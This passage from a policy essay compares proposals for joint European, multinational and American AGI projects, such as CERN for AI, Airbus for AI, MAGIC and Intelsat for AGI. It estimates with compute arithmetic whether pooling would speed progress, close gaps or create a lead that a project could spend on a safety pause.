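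The effect depends on each team staying as productive after the merger as it was before. If new layers of approval reduced what each laboratory gained from its own work from 0.7 to 0.5, the total would fall back to 0.9. Separate companies also share a good deal already. Burtsev points out that they hire from the same pool of people, use the same software and read each other's publications, so a merger would add only the exchange that competition now prevents.

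## European and multinational plans to catch up

An American project counts as faster only if it outpaces the leading companies. The European and multinational plans have an easier baseline to beat, because they mostly compare one joint project with many small separate ones. If the EU's 27 members each put €1.3 billion into one €35 billion project instead of spending it on separate AI projects, the joint project would have 27 times the budget of any national one. That is equivalent to 2.4 years of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. It would narrow Europe's gap with the leaders without making the world's first AGI arrive sooner.

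### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

Europe's public investments in general-purpose AI are "far too scattered", according to Juijn and colleagues. They cite a programme in which 16 EU countries train language models in their own languages on a total budget of less than €100 million, or about €6 million per country. The EU's shared supercomputers held about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, most of them from an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The Commission planned to add €800 million of AI infrastructure over three years, an amount Microsoft was investing about every four days.

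Juijn and colleagues would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which combines two AI chips, and house them on one to five campuses. They put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years:

- €13 billion for the superchips
- €5 billion for the connections between them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year
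- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for other operating costs

They expected this to make Europe competitive with the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026. By Nvidia's specifications, a GB200 equals about five H100s, so the project would have had around a million H100-equivalents. OpenAI used 1.74 million at the end of 2025, about half of them to serve customers. The European project would have had slightly more computing power for research than OpenAI if all its chips had been running by then. The September 2024 estimate was good, but the EU did not buy the chips.

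Even with this hardware, Juijn and colleagues advise Europe not to compete with American companies using the same approach, because the companies have more experience, secret methods developed over years and better infrastructure. They recommend that Europe instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected ideas, such as AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, and train large conventional models alongside them. The programmes and the conventional models would have to share the same chips. If ten programmes divided the superchips equally, each would have 20,000, half the number that Juijn and colleagues thought a campus needed to match the models the leading companies were then developing.

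In the second report, Petropoulos and colleagues base much of their research design on ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have five to seven years and wide freedom to fund outside teams, while permanent in-house teams would handle sensitive research and the largest models. Petropoulos and colleagues would be content if only about one programme in ten met its goal. If ten independent programmes each had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 65%.

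They want an institution that can "one day" advance the most capable systems in the world, "even if it doesn't do so from day one", but do not say when. A seven-year programme starting in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2033. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, think it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. It could therefore arrive before such a programme ends.

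Such a project might bring AGI itself forward only if it made a scientific breakthrough. Petropoulos and colleagues propose publishing the project's models openly at first, so American companies could quickly apply a new European method on many more chips. AGI would then come sooner for everyone, but Europe might be ahead only until its rivals copied the method.

### The "last chance"

Juijn and colleagues write that this "might be the EU's last chance to catch up" with foreign developers. They reason that the United States and China are investing heavily, and that catching up will cost more the longer Europe waits. One of them, Bálint Pataki, repeated the claim in The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance' to gain* (2024).

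A cost that rises every year is a good reason to start early, but it does not by itself set a deadline. They did not calculate how fast the gap was growing, how long their project would need to close it, or when the chance to do so would end. Fifteen months later, Juijn and other researchers from the Centre contributed to Negele and colleagues' report, which found that Europe still lagged on key measures and that European strategies were still too small for what was at stake. Its main proposal was an authoritative study of how Europe should prepare for AGI, a much more modest step than a €35 billion laboratory.

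### What the Commission has called a CERN for AI

In July 2024, von der Leyen proposed a CERN-style European AI Research Council. The Commission took up the proposal in its 2025 AI Continent Action Plan, which announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE).

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, hoped that RAISE would become the research half of its own proposal. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, it asked for a central laboratory independent of the Commission and free to pay competitive salaries. RAISE could begin on rented computers and later become the main user of the public share of the AI Gigafactories, a planned set of very large computing centres.

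That public share may be small. Abecassis and colleagues expect five Gigafactories with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But private companies will pay for part of them, and the EU will probably control only the share that public money buys. If public money covered a third of the cost, RAISE could use about 170,000 chips across the five sites. The Centre originally planned for 400,000, counting both chips in each superchip.

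At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since described the Gigafactories and a programme called AI for Science as "akin to a CERN for AI". Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They describe the Gigafactories as a series of supercomputers in different places, and AI for Science as largely a bundle of grant competitions.

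Hoos also co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, so he has his own plan to promote. But the complaint is fair if the goal is to reach the frontier. More computers will help European researchers, yet a scientist who wins a grant cannot direct all five Gigafactories to work on one model. The money would still be scattered in the way Juijn and colleagues criticised, though in larger amounts.

### Coalitions of middle powers

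Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling the resources of "bridge powers" around the world, not only in Europe. They cite an estimate of AI computing power in October 2025 that gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents and the other six G7 members a total of 79,000. The estimate covers only some of the world's chips. If the same ratio applied to all of them, the six countries would have had around 840,000 working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half as many as OpenAI. A joint project could not use them all without taking them from businesses and universities.

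The partnership is probably less affordable than the blueprint suggests. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading cluster to cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028, so the EU's existing commitments of more than €20 billion seem almost sufficient. But SpaceX's plans for 2027 alone come to $278 billion. That sum would pay for more than one cluster, but if the blueprint's estimates are too low by even a small fraction of the difference, the partnership could not afford to match the leading cluster.

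The blueprint aims for a model "at or near the frontier". Abecassis and colleagues think that pooled computing power will probably be enough for this in the next few years, and that the partnership could then keep pace with the leaders or even overtake them, though keeping pace would probably take much more investment. Since the members cannot match American spending in the short term, the partnership would focus on promising research that depends less on scale.

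The plans are also optimistic about recruitment, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who grew up in France or Canada and now work in California. A partnership could invite them home, but the figure doesn't measure how many would come.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company instead of a laboratory. Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other European countries would each contribute a public laboratory or a private developer, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere. These members would jointly train the basic models and sell them under one brand, and each country would then adapt them to its own languages and needs. The company would start with four laboratories, because 20 would be too hard to coordinate.

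Tan and colleagues argue that the company should begin by finding users for the good open models that already exist, rather than by training a $2 billion frontier model. This is sensible business advice, since by their figures ChatGPT has about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's Le Chat has less than 4% even in France. But it puts catching up second. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* accepts that better distribution will not be enough, and that middle powers will also have to close the gap in capability by coordinating their energy, computers, data and talent.

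Another option is to include the country that is already ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an allied partnership led by the United States, and Brundage's CERN for AI would include the leading companies. Members would start at the frontier rather than have to catch up, but they would remain dependent on the United States, which the bridge powers want to avoid.

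### What it takes to close a gap

A follower catches up in computing power only if its own grows faster than the leader's. If the leader has *k* times as much, and the leader's grows by a factor *g* each year and the follower's by *h*, the two are level after

years to catch up = log *k* ÷ (log *h* − log *g*)

Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's computing power and quadruples it every year. If the follower also quadruples its computing power every year, it stays two years behind. With sixfold annual growth it catches up in almost seven years, and with eightfold growth in four.

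The European plan would cost about €12 billion a year, or $14 billion at $1.15 to the euro. On average, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will each invest that much about every four weeks in 2026. OpenAI's budget for computing power alone is around $50 billion this year, roughly three times last year's, while the European budget would stay flat. If computing per dollar improved by 30% a year, a flat budget would increase the total computing power of the project's chips 2.3-fold in its second year and 1.7-fold in its third. Both are well below the fourfold growth OpenAI achieved in 2025.

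These figures allow a rough version of the calculation missing from the "last chance" claim. The table shows how long before the European project's whole cluster is running OpenAI would have reached the same computing power, assuming that OpenAI's computing power continues to quadruple.

| Whole cluster running | OpenAI's computing power (million H100-equivalents) | Europe's gap with the original 200,000 superchips | Europe's gap if the same money buys newer chips |
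|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 7 | 17 months | 14½ months |
| December 2027 | 28 | 29 months | 24 months |
| December 2028 | 111 | 41 months | 34 months |

With newer chips, each year of delay would therefore put the project almost ten months further behind. In December 2027 the project would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI had in December 2025, so this two-year gap hardly depends on whether OpenAI keeps growing so fast.

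The gap in research is about six months smaller, because a European laboratory would have no customers to serve and could use all its chips for research. If the laboratory also had algorithms as good as OpenAI's, a cluster that opened in December 2027 would be about ten months behind in effective compute. That would be a good position for a new laboratory, but the estimate assumes that it already knows OpenAI's algorithmic secrets.

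Closing the rest of the gap would take more money than any of the plans proposes. The project would have to build about 16 times as much capacity to equal OpenAI's 28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Based on the Centre's costs, adjusted for newer chips, this would cost around €400 billion, compared with the €24.5 billion budgeted for chips, connections and buildings. Matching just the half that OpenAI uses for research would cost €200 billion.

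The leader may also speed up. Abecassis and colleagues warn that gaps could widen dramatically once AI systems accelerate their own development. A follower that had been growing fast enough to catch up might then start falling behind again.

### Copying the leaders

Comparisons of computing power exaggerate the problem, however, because a follower can copy the leader. Algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, so last year's best model costs much less to reproduce than it did to create. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run cost $480 million in 2025 and would cost $1.1 billion in 2026. If algorithms tripled in efficiency over that year and computing per dollar rose by 30%, a follower could reproduce the 2025 model in 2026 for about $120 million. On this estimate, staying a year behind costs about a ninth as much as leading. The follower also saves on experiments,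 because the leader has already found what works.

DeepSeek is the usual example of catching up with fewer resources. Petropoulos and colleagues cite it as a relatively poorly resourced company whose success should encourage Europe. But a few months later, the Centre for Future Generations stressed that DeepSeek had still needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars, comparable to that of Western laboratories. DeepSeek may have spent far less than the leaders, but it had at least ten times as much money as the 16-country language programme, all in one organisation.

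Open models are a better guide to how close followers can stay. Abecassis and colleagues write that released open models are more than six months behind closed ones, but that some nearly match closed models in certain capabilities after three months. If the typical lag is about four months, companies with much less computing power than OpenAI are keeping up far better than you would expect from the table.

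But a short lag between open models and the frontier also raises the standard that a European project has to meet. If the project spent €35 billion on a model that was eight months behind the frontier, its members would have a worse model than an open one they could already download for free. Juijn and colleagues recognise this, and write that it makes less sense for the project to build everything itself if open models compete at the frontier. In that case, they think it should put more of its effort into improving those models and trying new approaches.

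Abecassis and colleagues accept that following closely behind may be adequate for many commercial purposes, but give several reasons not to rely on it. Licences can restrict how models are used, as Meta's licence for its Llama models does by forbidding most military uses. Governments may stop companies from releasing models that could help someone build a weapon. A country that always uses second-best AI makes its whole economy slightly less efficient, while the leaders collect the revenue that pays for the next model.

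The licences are probably the smallest of these problems for a government, because it would still have the model if the developer withdrew permission to use it. An end to open releases would be much more serious. The free alternative would stop improving, which would make a European project more valuable but also harder, because it would have less to copy.

Copying can bring a follower close to the frontier but not ahead of it. A four-month lag may not matter to a hospital or a ministry that wants a reliable model under European control, but it may be far too long for a country that fears what the first owner of AGI could do to it, especially if AI is by then improving itself.

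### What CERN and Airbus show

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could match American or Soviet physics alone. Hoos and Irgens attribute its success to six features, including an international treaty, decades of purely public funding, and a single site that brings together talent and equipment. CERN's success supports the claim that a joint European project can achieve more than separate national ones.

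CERN's history is much weaker evidence that such a project could catch up with fast-moving companies. CERN's members shared an expensive instrument that no company was racing to build. Its competitors were other public laboratories, which also needed many years for each new machine. The member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first circulated a beam in 2008. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson there in 2012, and the long wait had not changed what they were looking for. AI chips, by contrast, last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

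CERN also took a long time to set up. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in 1949, the treaty took effect in 1954, and the first accelerator started in 1957. Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty for this reason. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership under EU law, because the EU's supercomputing partnership took that form and was operating ten months after the Commission's proposal.

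The supercomputing partnership was set up quickly in law but was slow to recruit. Petropoulos and colleagues note that it had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, which it blamed partly on a shortage of specialists. The AI project would need 3,000. Hoos and Irgens want the treaty because it would protect the laboratory from industry and from the Commission, so the features they most admire in CERN would also take the longest to create.

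Tan and colleagues think a research consortium is the wrong model because its members tend to pursue 20 separate research agendas instead of one product. Airbus is the better precedent for a project that has to overtake a leading company, because it had to sell aircraft in direct competition with Boeing. France, Germany and later Britain and Spain divided the work among their industries, with Britain making the wings and Spain the tail sections.

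Airbus was also slow to catch up. France and Germany founded it in 1970, its first aircraft entered service in 1974, and it first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Governments could wait because an airliner can sell for decades, and Airbus built its first model until 2007. A leading AI model typically keeps its place for about seven weeks. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft industry of the 1960s differed from AI in important ways. A public AI company might find customers long before it caught up with its leading rivals, among governments that do not want to depend on an American or Chinese supplier, but those governments would be paying for independence rather than for the best model.

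## Projects designed to slow down, or to gain a lead and then pause

Other proposals call for a single project because it could go slowly. Some would have it go slowly from the start, while others would have it extend its lead first, so that it could pause at the most dangerous moment without losing to a rival.

### MAGIC and its ban

MAGIC, the sole developer that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, would be slow throughout. They say its core task would be safety and that it should not hurry to build the most powerful models. Researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would move on to more capable models only after building one that matched existing models and was provably safe. If they could not prove that a model was safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence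 or a breakthrough.

This plan is slow because it bans large training runs worldwide, not because it merges the developers. The same researchers and chips, combined in a project meant to win a race, might reach AGI sooner than the separate companies. If governments imposed the ban but never set up MAGIC, progress would be at least as slow. Without the ban, less cautious companies could soon overtake MAGIC. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal, also relies on a worldwide cap on computing power to keep MAGIC out of a race.

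The ban would be severe. In July 2025, the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times the suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that had kept to the limit would have been about four and a half years behind in training compute.

But the limit would become less strict as algorithms improved. By Berg and Ho's figures, GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run at the limit could match GPT-4 after a little under three years. Hausenloy and colleagues foresee this problem and would lower the limit over time. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to cut it by two-thirds each year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single server with eight H100 chips could reach in about two weeks.

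If the limit fell far enough to cover a single server, the ban would be much harder to enforce. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that cloud companies block large runs, and they cite an expert's estimate that probably only about 30 organisations could gather enough chips for a frontier model, but far more can buy one server. However, the limit might not have to fall so fast, because a ban on large experiments would probably also slow the improvement of algorithms.

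Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safety research would probably advance faster with many independent groups and approaches than in a centralised project. This matters more for MAGIC than for other projects, because MAGIC could not build more capable models until its safety research succeeded. Merging the researchers could therefore delay AGI by delaying the proofs of safety. As an alternative, they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure and control.

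### Brundage's order of work

Brundage's joint project would not speed up until its third stage. The partners would begin by designing chips and data centres that could protect a model's weights even against the most capable states. Next they would pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on rules for building more capable ones. In the third stage, they would combine computing power, engineers and secret methods to advance AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute the benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the models.

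He expects AI to advance faster in the third stage, both because the partners would pool chips and methods and because they would move computing power from automated safety research to capabilities work. Some of that acceleration would only undo an earlier slowdown. If the partners had devoted half their chips to safety, moving them back would double the computing power available for capabilities, which equals six months of progress if computing power grows fourfold a year. Companies that had never moved those chips to safety would already have been using them for capabilities.

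Brundage would delay pooling capabilities because he thinks thieves, including reckless ones, would probably steal the project's latest advances. He also thinks that without a clear safety plan, things could go wrong quickly as capabilities increase. Putting security first would also protect the project's lead, because if a rival can copy the weights, a pause only gives it time to do so.

The delay is risky because Brundage's plan does not stop companies from improving their models during the first two stages. If one of them reached AGI before the third stage, the pooling would come too late to make AGI faster or safer. He does not say how long each stage would last, but his proposed start suggests a slow build-up. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second company would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. If each increase tripled the shares and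 took six months, they would reach 81% after four increases, or two years.

He thinks a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time on safety. Its lead would also reduce the danger from small developers, because they could not catch up even by ignoring safety. If the partners had not met their safety standard in time, they could slow down and use their chips for beneficial applications instead. But he accepts that the number of competent developers outside the project might limit how long they could do this.

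### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, Forethought published a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill for an organisation he calls "Intelsat for AGI". The plan also appeared as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). The nine founding members would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The US would have 52% of the votes, and the other founders would share 15%. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, so it would not have to merge any.

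Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, however, a developer could still exceed the limit of 10^27 FLOP with the project's permission, but would have to accept inspections to confirm that the model could not automate much AI research.

MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can go slowly at crucial points. It would gain this lead by doing training runs three or ten times larger than it otherwise would. How much time the larger runs save depends on how fast computing power grows and on whether the calculation includes improvements in algorithms.

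| Size of the run compared with no project | If training compute grows 4× a year | If growth slows to 3× a year | If effective compute grows 12× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times larger | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 times larger | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |

Growth in compute may well slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to prepare and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next one. A tenfold increase in compute would then save more time, but the project would also take longer to achieve it. If preparing the larger run took an extra eight months, a saving of 20 months would shrink to 12.

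MacAskill would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for developers having more control, including the ability to stop and start. He expects far more work on safety once AI systems can do research, so he would rather have extra time after that point than before it. These systems would not need to be perfectly aligned (always acting as people intend). If they were only about as capable as humans, he thinks people could control them or pay them to do the work. He suggests that even pauses of a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

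He has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. If either is true, there is less reason to accept an earlier AGI in exchange for the ability to pause.

MacAskill's voting rules would make it easier to hold back a finished model than to stop a training run. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so America's partners could block it. He does not list a pause in training among the decisions that need these majorities, which suggests that the US could make or refuse one with its 52% of the votes. The partners could still force a stop in two ways. The policy for building larger models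 would need a two-thirds majority and could state in advance when training must end. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, though MacAskill suspects that the US would not accept this.

The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreements were. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, negotiations for permanent agreements began in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. MacAskill would allow until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came sooner. Competition from national and regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later helped bring about Intelsat's privatisation in 2001. An AGI monopoly might not last long either, but MacAskill needs it mainly while AI is improving fastest.

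### How going faster could buy time

Brundage and MacAskill both hope that a large lead would give a project time to be careful. The argument for speeding up first has four steps:

1. Merging speeds up the leading country.
2. Its rival speeds up by less, or not at all.
3. The leading country's lead therefore grows.
4. The project can spend the extra lead on caution, and will do so.

A merger would probably speed up the leader. Combining the chips of the five large American developers was worth about six months in effective compute at the end of 2025. It is far less certain whether China would speed up just as much in response. Even if China did not, the lead would grow only if the project could stop others from copying its work, so it might have to stop releasing its best models to the public.

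Suppose that the leading American company would reach AGI in January 2030 and China nine months later, and that each would then need 12 more months to reach superintelligence. If the US wants to get there at least three months before China, a single project could pause for up to six months. If the companies stay separate, the leader cannot risk a pause, because another American company is only two months behind.

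| What happens | US reaches AGI | US lead over China | Longest pause | US reaches superintelligence | Months from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies stay separate | Jan 2030 | 9 months | None | Jan 2031 | 12 |
| Merger saves no time | Jan 2030 | 9 months | 6 months | Jul 2031 | 18 |
| Merger saves 6 months | Jul 2029 | 15 months | 12 months | Jul 2031 | 24 |
| Merger saves 6 months; China gains 4 | Jul 2029 | 11 months | 8 months | Mar 2031 | 20 |
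| Merger saves 6 months; China gains 9 | Jul 2029 | 6 months | 3 months | Oct 2030 | 15 |
| Merger saves no time; better security costs China 6 months | Jan 2030 | 15 months | 12 months | Jan 2032 | 24 |

A merger makes a six-month pause possible even if it saves no time, because it removes the American competitor. A law requiring all American companies to pause together would have the same effect.

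The merger saves six months and doubles the pause, but superintelligence still arrives in July 2031, because China's schedule sets that date however fast the American project works. The world therefore has six months less before AGI and six months more between AGI and superintelligence.

Giving up time before AGI to gain time after it is a good exchange if MacAskill is right that time is more valuable once AI systems can help with safety research. Researchers could also study the dangerous system directly instead of guessing what it would be like. But AI systems that can do research may do little to speed up a treaty negotiation or a vote in Congress. If governments are less prepared than scientists, six months before AGI could be more valuable than six months after it.

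If China gains four months in response, the American project can still pause for longer than it could have without accelerating, but superintelligence arrives four months earlier. If China gains nine months, superintelligence arrives nine months earlier and the pause shrinks to three months, which leaves the project less time for caution than it would have had without accelerating.

Better security gives the project the same 12-month pause as a faster merger without bringing AGI forward, and superintelligence arrives six months later than with the merger. For anyone who wants time for caution, a lead gained by protecting secrets is therefore better than one gained by building faster, if both are available. Outside merger plans, IFP, an American think tank, also recommends extending the United States' lead in AI to give the country more time.

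A project with a large enough lead to proceed cautiously could also use that lead to dominate other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if AI improved fast enough, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. Instead of pausing, the project might then use its lead to build an army or prevent others from developing superintelligence.

For this reason, some people who worry about AI would rather keep leads small. In Forethought's 2024 note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest that the leading developer might be required to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, this would keep the competitors within about 11 months of the leader. The rule would protect them from domination but also limit how long the leader could safely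 pause. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising AGI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

### Would a project founded to win agree to stop?

Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a centralised project would use its lead to proceed cautiously. They write that if the US merges its developers partly to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time might become politically harder, even with a larger lead.

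The officials who had to approve a pause would be the ones who had told Congress that America must not lose. The evidence of danger would probably be technical and disputed, while anyone could understand that China was catching up. The U.S.-China Commission's call for a program "racing to and acquiring" AGI would make it hard for a president to announce that the country had stopped just before reaching it.

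The Manhattan Project gives some support to the objection. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. One of them, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. This suggests that a project can continue after the rival it was created to beat is gone. It does not prove that such projects cannot stop, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

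The objection could cancel the whole benefit of acceleration. In the example above, the merger that saved six months could pause for up to 12 months, and the one that saved no time could pause for up to six. If the faster project would use only half of its lead because its founders had promised to win, both projects would pause for six months, but the faster one would reach superintelligence in January 2031 and the slower one in July.

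Private companies may be no better at stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. She thinks a government project would have an advantage because it could set one standard for when to stop without fearing that a domestic competitor would ignore it. Even a project that was reluctant to pause might therefore pause for longer than companies racing each other.

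Brundage proposes founding the project for a different purpose. He compares it to CERN instead of the Manhattan Project because he thinks a project's initial framing influences what it becomes. A project that had spent its first years on security and safety would have staff whose careers depended on both. Politicians whose main concern is China would probably be less willing to support it, though, so the version most likely to pause may also have the most trouble getting funding.

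### Making it easier to stop

Founders could also write rules that make stopping easier. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralise AGI development, but proposes ways to make a centralised project safer. She wants its leaders to keep the option of giving up the race if they find strong evidence that they cannot build AGI safely.

Her most important proposal would make the project stop unless its board agreed to continue. Before training a large model, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. They would need a new one after the main part of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more data or systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step, so nobody would need the courage to order a halt if the evidence was ambiguous.

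Congress would give the board its powers by law, and the board's members would be civilians who understood the risks of advanced AI. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, as with the boards that oversee American nuclear facilities. This offers some protection against a president who wants to press ahead, but he could still nominate people who shared his priorities, and Congress could change the law. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power, and no set of rules could fully prevent that.

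Emergencies would need a faster procedure than a board vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a senior colleague on duty. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

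She would keep the people who track China's progress separate from those who build AGI, because the builders could use an exaggerated Chinese threat to justify going faster. Several scientists from the Manhattan Project later blamed its lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Accurate intelligence would matter just as much to a project that wanted to pause. In the example above, American officials who believed that China was three months behind, when it was really 15, would not pause.

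A lead eventually runs out, so Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for extending the pause by agreement. If the US stopped because of an imminent danger, it would tell China, offer evidence that China could check, and try to negotiate a treaty. Each country would then need a way to confirm that the other had stopped. One option is to build controls into AI chips that block forbidden training runs. She cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, while RAND expects that developing and deploying such controls could take several years. Work that began on the first day of a 12-month pause would not be finished before the pause ended, so she proposes starting it alongside the AGI project, in a separate government laboratory.

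The rules would also limit how fast AI systems could speed up the project's own research. If AI made development 30 times faster, she writes, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work. The limit would slow the project during an intelligence explosion, when a merged project might otherwise gain the most. Rivals without such a limit could catch up quickly, so it makes most sense for a project with a large lead or a treaty.

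Even routine reviews would use up some of the time that a merger saves. Suppose that four two-week reviews held up each new model, and that the project needed three generations of models to reach AGI. The reviews would take 24 weeks, nearly all of the six months saved by combining the five developers' chips. The delay would be shorter if staff could prepare the next model while the board considered the last one.

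Long pauses are likely under these rules, because nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the project would effectively delay AGI until researchers made the necessary breakthroughs. If those took three years, a merged project that had saved six months would reach AGI two and a half years later than companies without such rules.

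Governments could impose similar checkpoints without merging companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that separate companies might need approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. That would let the US slow all its developers at once, without first speeding any of them up.

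## What could cancel the gain

Berg and Ho expect a merger to bring a 4.5-fold gain in effective compute, equal to about seven months of progress. That leaves little margin for a project that has to combine rival companies, vet their staff and answer to a government. If all work stopped for eight months during the merger, AGI would arrive later than without the merger.

A halt like that would delay AGI, whereas a theft by China would only shrink the American lead.

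### Joining the companies

Nobody has merged rival frontier developers, so the closest evidence comes from reorganisations within single companies. Google announced in April 2023 that it was combining its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Three weeks later it said it was already training their joint model, Gemini. The first versions came out that December, and the most capable one in February 2024, ten months after Google announced the merger. Meta's new laboratory took about nine months to release its first model, Muse Spark.

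Much of that time was ordinary development, and Gemini's early start suggests that a merger need not halt training. But Google's merger was an easy case, because both laboratories already had the same owner and used the same chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI have different investors and suppliers, and their engineers have written software for different mixtures of chips. A government would also have to decide who owned the results and what happened to employees' shares, and the owners might go to court. Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years for building a merged lab, but that also has to cover new security, and he does not say how much of that time the merger itself would take.

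If new chips keep arriving, a halt in research delays the project by less than the length of the halt. In six months without research, the project would miss a 1.7-fold improvement in algorithms, but its computing power would still double, so later milestones would slip by a little under three months. They would slip by the full six months only if new data centres also stopped opening.

The project could avoid most of the disruption by keeping the best company's team and software and gradually giving that team the other companies' chips. The gain in computing power would then also be gradual, and the other companies' researchers would contribute less.

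### Committees and votes

In its 2024 note, Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic, but offers no evidence or estimate. A lasting slowdown can do more harm than a delay at the start, because the time lost grows as the project runs. If bureaucracy slowed progress by 10%, it would cancel a seven-month gain in about six years, or in about three years if it slowed progress by 20%.

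Companies have committees too, and Google, one of the largest companies in the world, has still built models that reached the top of Epoch AI's index. A merger would also end some negotiations between companies, such as those over renting each other's chips.

Votes among states could add delays that no company faces. Under MacAskill's plan, the policy for building larger models would need two thirds of the votes, and the nine founders together have 67%. If one founder objected, the others would need votes from states that joined later. A dispute over that policy could hold up training and delay AGI, whereas one over releasing a finished model would mainly delay the income from it.

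### Security rules

Many researchers would need a security clearance before they could start. Background checks for an American top-secret clearance have often taken more than six months, though the government can let people begin work on an interim clearance.

Foreign staff are a harder problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of the top researchers an American superintelligence project would need. If the project excluded 30% of its researchers, and doubling the staff raises output by about 40% (a λ of 0.5 in the equation from Jones), its work on algorithms would slow by 16%. Algorithms would then improve about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The project might still have more researchers than any one company had before the merger, in which case losing staff would reduce the benefit of pooling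 them but would not by itself make the project slower than a company.

Secret projects also divide their staff into compartments, so that a spy in one learns little about the others. This keeps researchers from sharing ideas, which was a reason for bringing them together. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer resisted the practice and held regular meetings where scientists discussed the whole project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a team running calculations there finished three problems in nine months without knowing their purpose, then nine in three months after he got permission to explain it. Some of the improvement came from better ways of using the calculating machines, several of which the team thought of once it understood the work.

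In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that intense surveillance and air-gapping (keeping computers off outside networks) would be costly and might deter talented people. They add that such security would probably concentrate the project so much that a single military attack could do great damage.

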